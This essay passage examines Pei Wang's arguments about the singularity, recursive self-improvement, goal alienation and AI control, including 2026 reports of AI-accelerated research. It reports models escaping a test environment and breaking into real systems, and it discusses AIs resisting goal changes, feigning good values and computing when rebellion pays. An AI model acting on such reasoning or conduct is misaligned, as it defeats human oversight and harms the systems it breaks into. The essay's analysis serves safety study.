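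If Wang, Liu and Dougherty fall back on defining intelligence as the mechanism, intelligence may still have a ceiling, but that ceiling no longer limits how fast a machine can learn. If they define it as S′(t), they have given no reason to expect a ceiling.

However, faster hardware does not amount to recursive self-improvement. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Roman Yampolskiy points out that a system with more memory performs better but is no better at improving itself. To get better at that, it would have to design a faster kind of memory, not just acquire more of the same kind.

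### Faster minds and more of them

Hutter separates a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument for a speed explosion. If computing speed doubles every two years and human-level AIs then take over the research, their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, they would complete infinitely many doublings in four years.

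Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a speed explosion in the strict mathematical sense, and engineering difficulties might stop it much earlier. Factories and experiments also take time, which faster thinking does not eliminate. But the AIs never need a better mechanism than the one they started with, so Wang's ceiling cannot block a speed explosion.

The effect of extra computing speed depends on what is sped up. Hutter imagines a virtual world inhabited by software minds. If the minds and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world has slowed down. If only the minds speed up, they can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, though perhaps only up to a limit set by the information they have. Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible if computing resources stay fixed, even with better algorithms,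 which partly supports Wang.

The extra computing power could also run more minds. Each would be no more intelligent than before, but a larger society could produce more inventions a year. Hutter is unsure whether such a society would count as a superintelligence. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. Still, a million copies of a good human researcher, each working at ten times human speed, would be an enormous change, even if none of them exceeded Wang's limit on intelligence.

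### Do improvements get smaller?

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a general argument for runaway improvement, which Yampolskiy summarises. If one AI can design a slightly more capable AI, and that AI can do the same, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. The argument relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 25th successor is almost eleven times as intelligent as the original.

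Walsh doubts that gains continue in this way. Most AI systems have improved quickly at first and then with increasing difficulty. If each gain is half the size of the one before, a system can improve itself forever without more than doubling its intelligence, as in the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up to an infinite total, as in the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ….

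Both sums are correct, but the harmonic series grows extremely slowly, taking more than 12,000 terms to reach 10. If every generation took a year to build, growth would be unlimited but nothing like an explosion. If each generation took half as long as the last, however, the same series would become infinite in twice the time the first generation took. One can therefore conclude little from the size of each gain without knowing how long it takes, and only observation of real AI research can supply either figure.

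Walsh also objects, much as Wang does, that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He wrote in 2016 that deep-learning systems had become better at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself, and that every advance in the method had come from human effort. Yampolskiy thinks this is probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion, but answers that a system better than people in every domain would also be better at AI research.

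### Anthropic's research in 2026

AI systems began to speed up AI research without first surpassing people in every domain. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invited the non-profit evaluator METR to study its internal data and interview its staff in 2026. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

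Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that judgment.

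Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company's unreleased models contradict the view that progress made a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at an unchanged rate. The public models alone could support that view.

Wang, Liu and Dougherty asked for evidence about a single system that improves itself, and METR's finding does not provide it. The progress came from a company with human researchers, a lot of computing power and a series of models that help build their successors. METR also reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

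Still, the demand now looks too narrow, because a company can use each model to build the next. If the company and its models count as one system, its S′(t) has roughly doubled, which cannot happen in a G-type system. But a single doubling does not show that the system is R-type, because it is compatible with exponential growth, growth like t², and one step up from a steady rate to a higher one.

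In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI help the doubling implies. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to √(labour × computing power), so with the same computing power, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

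On this account, Walsh was right that improvements get harder to find, but so far AI's growing contribution has more than made up for it. That contribution must keep growing to maintain the new pace, because the human workforce is expanding no faster than before. If it grows faster than the problems get harder, progress will accelerate further, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Wang's ceiling could still exist, since METR's index measures what models can do, not how close their learning mechanism is to a limit. But the ceiling gives no reason to expect the acceleration to stop soon.

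### Altman's remark

On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter rejected this in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They use Vinge's sense of the word, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and improves itself too fast for people to predict or control, and they argue that today's models do neither. A model's weights stay fixed after training, and people have to start a new training run to produce a better model. Shortly before Altman spoke, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter point out that the model was unchanged afterwards and had learned nothing from the break-in. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, they also deny that there is a single scale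 of intelligence on which machines could overtake people.

In that sense of the word, Altman's claim was premature. Three months later, METR still found that AI could not carry out the most important parts of model training by itself. But fixed weights are a weak argument against recursive improvement, because a model can help build a better one without changing itself. Riemer and Peter acknowledge that models already generate training data and write code for the systems around them, but stress that people initiate every round of this work. Even if people continued to do so, each round could take less time than the one before.

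## Would such a system escape human understanding and control?

The third presumption is that once AI passes the human level, its entire future is beyond human comprehension. In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty reply that nobody can build an AGI without a reasonably good understanding of how intelligence works in general. The designers specify the learning mechanism, which stays the same however much the system learns. They conclude that the system's behaviour will remain "understandable and predictable in principle".

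Wang, Liu and Dougherty conclude only that AGI need not make the future *completely* incomprehensible and uncontrollable. People might still understand it only partly and hardly control it. They say little more about control in the paper, but Wang had argued about it with the Singularity Institute six years earlier.

### The 2012 dialogue on safety

In their dialogue, Luke Muehlhauser and Wang disagreed about how to define intelligence. But both accepted that, depending on what "AGI" meant, it would probably arrive this century, it might threaten human existence, and a good outcome would take careful effort. Muehlhauser then asked about a policy he and Anna Salamon had recommended, which was to speed up research on safety and slow down research on capabilities so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe.

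Wang rejected the policy, writing that banning research because of imaginary risks does as much harm as risky research. He also thought that safety research could not come first. An adaptive system's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so people would have to make it safe mainly by educating it. They would learn to do this by working with "baby AGIs", as parents learn by raising children. Likewise, he argued, nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals.

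Wang gave three reasons why no design could guarantee safety. The goals a system derives from experience may depart from those its designers gave it. People also disagree about almost everything, so it is unclear who would decide what the original goals should be. And a system with the right goals can still do damage out of ignorance in a new situation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher most closely associated with the Institute, called his approach "Friendly AI". Muehlhauser conceded that it looked impossible at the time, but he supported research on it because it might be the only way to secure a good future. He added that much safety work, such as finding out what people want, did not require an AGI. He also asked whether Wang's call for more research on all related topics would justify making a bird flu virus deadlier. Wang replied that nobody yet had the evidence to ask others to slow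 down, but he did not address the virus example.

One reader who commented on the dialogue argued that Wang had given a reason not to fund safety theory, but no reason to keep funding capability research. If raising an AGI is like raising a child, only with a less certain outcome, the reader thought it sounded like a bad thing to attempt, because children routinely grow up to be awful people. Other readers answered that developers could monitor an AGI's thoughts, raise it in a controlled virtual world and copy the designs that turned out well. They also doubted that one country or group could slow progress everywhere by stopping its own work. Another reader said that average children grow up to be average people, not Genghis Khan, and someone replied that an average person with superhuman power might be very dangerous.

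Wang's one argument against slowing down was that it would delay the systems from which people could learn about safety. This argument supports small experiments under close supervision, but not building stronger systems before anyone has learned from the weak ones.

### How a derived goal can override its parent

In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang explains why goals drift. A complex goal takes many steps to achieve, so NARS derives further goals as means to it. Each possible goal has a desire-value, which measures how desirable it is given all the goals NARS has considered. When two goals conflict, the one with the higher desire-value takes priority.

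Suppose a system of this kind runs a greenhouse, with desire-values simplified to single numbers. Its operators tell it to water the plants, a goal with a desire-value of 0.7. It learns that it cannot water them from an empty cistern, so it derives the goal of keeping the cistern full, with a value of 0.6. Later it learns that a full cistern also helps to fight fires and cool the building, two other goals its operators gave it. Each of these supports a full cistern at 0.9. If the three sources of support count equally, the cistern's desire-value rises to (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.8. Then there is a drought, and watering the plants would drain the cistern. Since 0.8 is more than 0.7, the system keeps the cistern full and lets the plants die, even though it first stored the water for them.

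Wang uses the term "goal alienation" for a derived goal becoming independent of the goal it came from. He builds on the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea of "functional autonomy", in which something a person first did as a means becomes an end in itself. A system with limited memory cannot keep track of where all its goals came from. It may also benefit from pursuing a derived goal after the parent goal has lapsed, because the derived goal may still serve other goals.

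Designers could restrict a system to goals it can prove consistent with the original ones, but Wang says the result would be a conventional computer without any intelligence. He also sees goal alienation as the source of much that people admire in themselves, such as enjoying art, music and games for their own sake, whatever purpose these once served.

Wang, Liu and Dougherty deny that goal alienation means AI will get out of control. Every alienated goal still comes from a parent goal and a belief, and educators can influence the system's beliefs. The greenhouse operators could have taught the system that plants come first in a drought, but only if they had thought of droughts.

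### Would a system protect its original goals?

Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals, the ones it pursues as means to other goals, would change with experience, but he expected an advanced AGI to protect its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. He took the argument from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. For example, someone devoted to saving a forest would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to trees.

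Wang had not been able to get Bostrom's paper and guessed that it made extra assumptions. The two agree on another of its claims, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Wang calls intelligence "morally neutral" because designers can give a system any goals to start with.

Bostrom shows that an agent has a reason to preserve its goals, but not that it will succeed. In the greenhouse system, a goal that began as a means becomes stronger than the goal it served, without the system ever deciding to stop caring about plants. A more capable system might notice and correct such drift, which would make Bostrom's argument more relevant as systems improve.

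Both views are worrying, because a system may lose the good goals its designers gave it if Wang is right, and a system with bad goals will resist its designers' attempts to correct them if Bostrom is right. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) looks for higher-level goals that would either keep a self-modifying system's goals stable or moderate how they change.

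Wang answered Yudkowsky more fully in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, a paper for the AGI conference of December 2012. Yudkowsky had assumed that an AI could keep its goals knowably stable through many changes to itself. Wang (2012) objects that a system with limited resources cannot know the exact consequences of its actions, including its changes to itself. He argues that an AGI should have many separately specified goals, some of them vague, and compromise among them. He adds that the input goals do not determine how AI will affect society.

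In the same paper, he replies to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had argued that an AGI would develop certain "basic drives", such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, whatever goals people gave it. Wang accepts that such drives are very likely to appear, but calls this "only half of the story", because a system that seeks resources also has other goals and need not pursue resources at all costs. People, too, have goals that would be dangerous if they cared about nothing else. He concludes that the solution, for humans and machines alike, is to keep such goals from becoming dominant, not to prevent them from forming.

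This is a sensible objection to the idea of a machine fixated on a single goal. But Wang's own account of desire-values gives a reason to worry about the drives Omohundro listed. The cistern goal became dominant because several other goals supported it. Resources and survival help with nearly every goal, so nearly every goal would support them. Educators could teach a system to value restraint, but Wang does not show that restraint would outweigh these drives.

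### Raising a baby AGI

Wang's fullest answer to fears of an AI takeover is *Safe Baby AGI*, a short 2015 paper he wrote with Jordi Bieger and Kristinn Thórisson, one of the researchers behind AERA. The paper responds to the "fast takeoff" hypothesis that a roughly human-level AI would improve itself immensely within seconds, hours or days. It sets aside the danger that people will misuse AI.

Wang, Liu and Dougherty argue that an AGI will start out weak, with no experience and only the knowledge and resources its developers give it. A baby AGI could not charm its guards into releasing it or hide how intelligent it was. But only the first system would have to start this way. Wang says in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that once people have educated one system, they can copy its memory into another, which then skips its education.

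Bieger and his co-authors add that a system could acquire vast amounts of knowledge once it could read and had internet access. Today's language models are trained on an enormous amount of text before release, so they have no comparable infancy afterwards.

The paper also argues that people would have time to intervene, because even the boldest predictions do not have an AI going from harmless to catastrophic in one step. Developers should be able to see whether a system is rapidly improving itself, gathering resources or learning harmful skills. They could confine it, keep it in a virtual world, reset it or monitor it. Bieger and colleagues take these measures from Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of responses to AGI risk. They report that objections to the measures often rest on an AGI's superior intelligence, which an early system would not have. This argument supports using the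 measures on early systems but does not settle whether they would work on later ones.

Even in an early system, good behaviour may be hard to interpret. Stuart Armstrong, in *The challenges of bringing up AIs* (2012), lists three ways an AGI could appear to be learning good values when it was not. Its teachers might be training it to lie, it might behave quite differently outside the training environment, or it might have misunderstood a category such as "human" or "suffering". Parents never have to explain most of what they mean because their child shares so much with them, but an AGI might not share as much with its teachers.

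Ben Goertzel replied to Armstrong that he expected OpenCog, his own AGI project, to learn to be ethical because he understood its design, not because he simply assumed an AGI would resemble a child. OpenCog stores its goals explicitly, so developers could look for signs of deception while it was young and doing simple things. He admitted that its reasoning might be hard to follow once it became complex. Another commenter thought inspection could catch a lying young AGI, but could not show how it would behave in very different circumstances or whether it had the right categories. Education could therefore appear to work until the system was too powerful to correct.

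Finally, Bieger and his co-authors doubt that an AGI would choose to rebel. It would have many goals and limited time, and might regard people as partners. It would also know that it makes mistakes. A failed attempt to seize power could lead to its destruction, and even gathering information might reveal its plans. A more powerful AI might also be waiting to seize power too.

How much this deters a system depends on what it has to lose. If it would gain *G* by succeeding and lose *L* by failing, rebellion has a positive expected value when the chance of success is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). If it would lose three times what it would gain, the chance must be above 75%. A system that expects its developers to replace it soon has less to lose, and if it would lose only a tenth of what it would gain, a chance above about 9% is enough.

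A system that saw the risk might wait and conceal its plans, as Bieger and his co-authors acknowledge. Developers might then miss the warning signs on which the paper relies. Because the system is fallible, it could also overestimate its chances, rebel and do great damage before it failed.

### Is it enough to understand the mechanism?

*Safe Baby AGI* states that nobody can predict the medium- to long-term behaviour of a fallible, adaptive system in a complex environment, even with the system's full source code. Three years later, Wang and his new co-authors wrote that an AGI's behaviour is predictable in principle.

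The two statements are compatible if people can understand how a system learns without being able to foresee what it will do. Wang, Liu and Dougherty support this reading in the 2018 paper, where they say that knowing the design of NARS is not enough to predict accurately how it will handle a task. Only an observer who knew every relevant factor would see its decisions as predetermined.

Wang writes in his book that if someone fully controlled a system's experience, its behaviour would be fully predictable, but the system could not be fully intelligent. People therefore could not fully predict anything that Wang would call an AGI. With a complete record of its experience, they might still explain its actions afterwards. Meteorologists similarly understand the physics of the atmosphere but cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day next month.

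Understanding the mechanism is still worthwhile, and it answers the third presumption as Wang and his co-authors worded it, because people who have that understanding do not face a completely incomprehensible future. The designers of NARS know, for instance, that its teachers can always change its beliefs, though this may take a lot of evidence. If 999 observations support a belief and none count against it, 999 contrary observations would lower its frequency only to 0.5.

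Controlling a system is different from understanding it. The programmers of a chess engine can understand every line of its code and still lose to it every time, while people can switch off a program they do not understand. To control a system, people have to notice in time that something is going wrong and have the power to stop it. Understanding how the system works helps them notice, but does not give them power over a system that can resist them.

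Wang's comparison with children is weakest here. Parents cannot guarantee that a child will behave well, but no child grows up strong enough to overpower everyone else. An AGI might become that powerful, since Wang and his co-authors set no limit on its total problem-solving score.

Muehlhauser said in 2012 that if a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to finish the video game *Super Mario Bros.* within 30 minutes, people could be fairly confident that it would succeed, even if they could not predict each move. People can make this kind of prediction without a theory of how the machine works, but they need to know its final goal. If goals drift as Wang describes, they may not know it.

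### Systems trained without a theory of intelligence

Wang, Liu and Dougherty's reassurance is based on the assumption that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. But developers built language models without a theory of intelligence. They design a network and a training procedure, but nobody specifies the methods a model develops for solving problems. Wang can reply that language models are not AGI, but then the reassurance does not cover the most capable AI systems that exist.

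Wang's emphasis on education has held up better. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely through the examples and feedback they give it in training, as he would expect. However, he said in 2012 that a theory of how to educate an AGI would require a good understanding of how it works, and today's developers don't have that understanding of their systems.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems after being told they were in a simulation. It found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it could not identify a single root cause in their training. Wang's warning that a system can do harm through ignorance fits these incidents only partly, because the models had evidence that should have corrected what they had been told.

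Wang had restated his position seven months earlier, in the February 2026 update of his online overview. He accepts that AGI could change the fate of the human species for better or worse, and that many crucial problems remain open. He argues that solving them requires speeding up AGI research, not slowing it down, and that some widespread fears come from misconceptions about what AGI is.

In 2012 Wang could say that safety researchers had no AGI to study. By his definition they still have none, but they have many capable systems whose behaviour they cannot fully explain. They can study these systems without anyone speeding up work on stronger ones. Wang's argument is stronger as a case for his own kind of research, which aims at systems that store their goals and beliefs as explicit statements.
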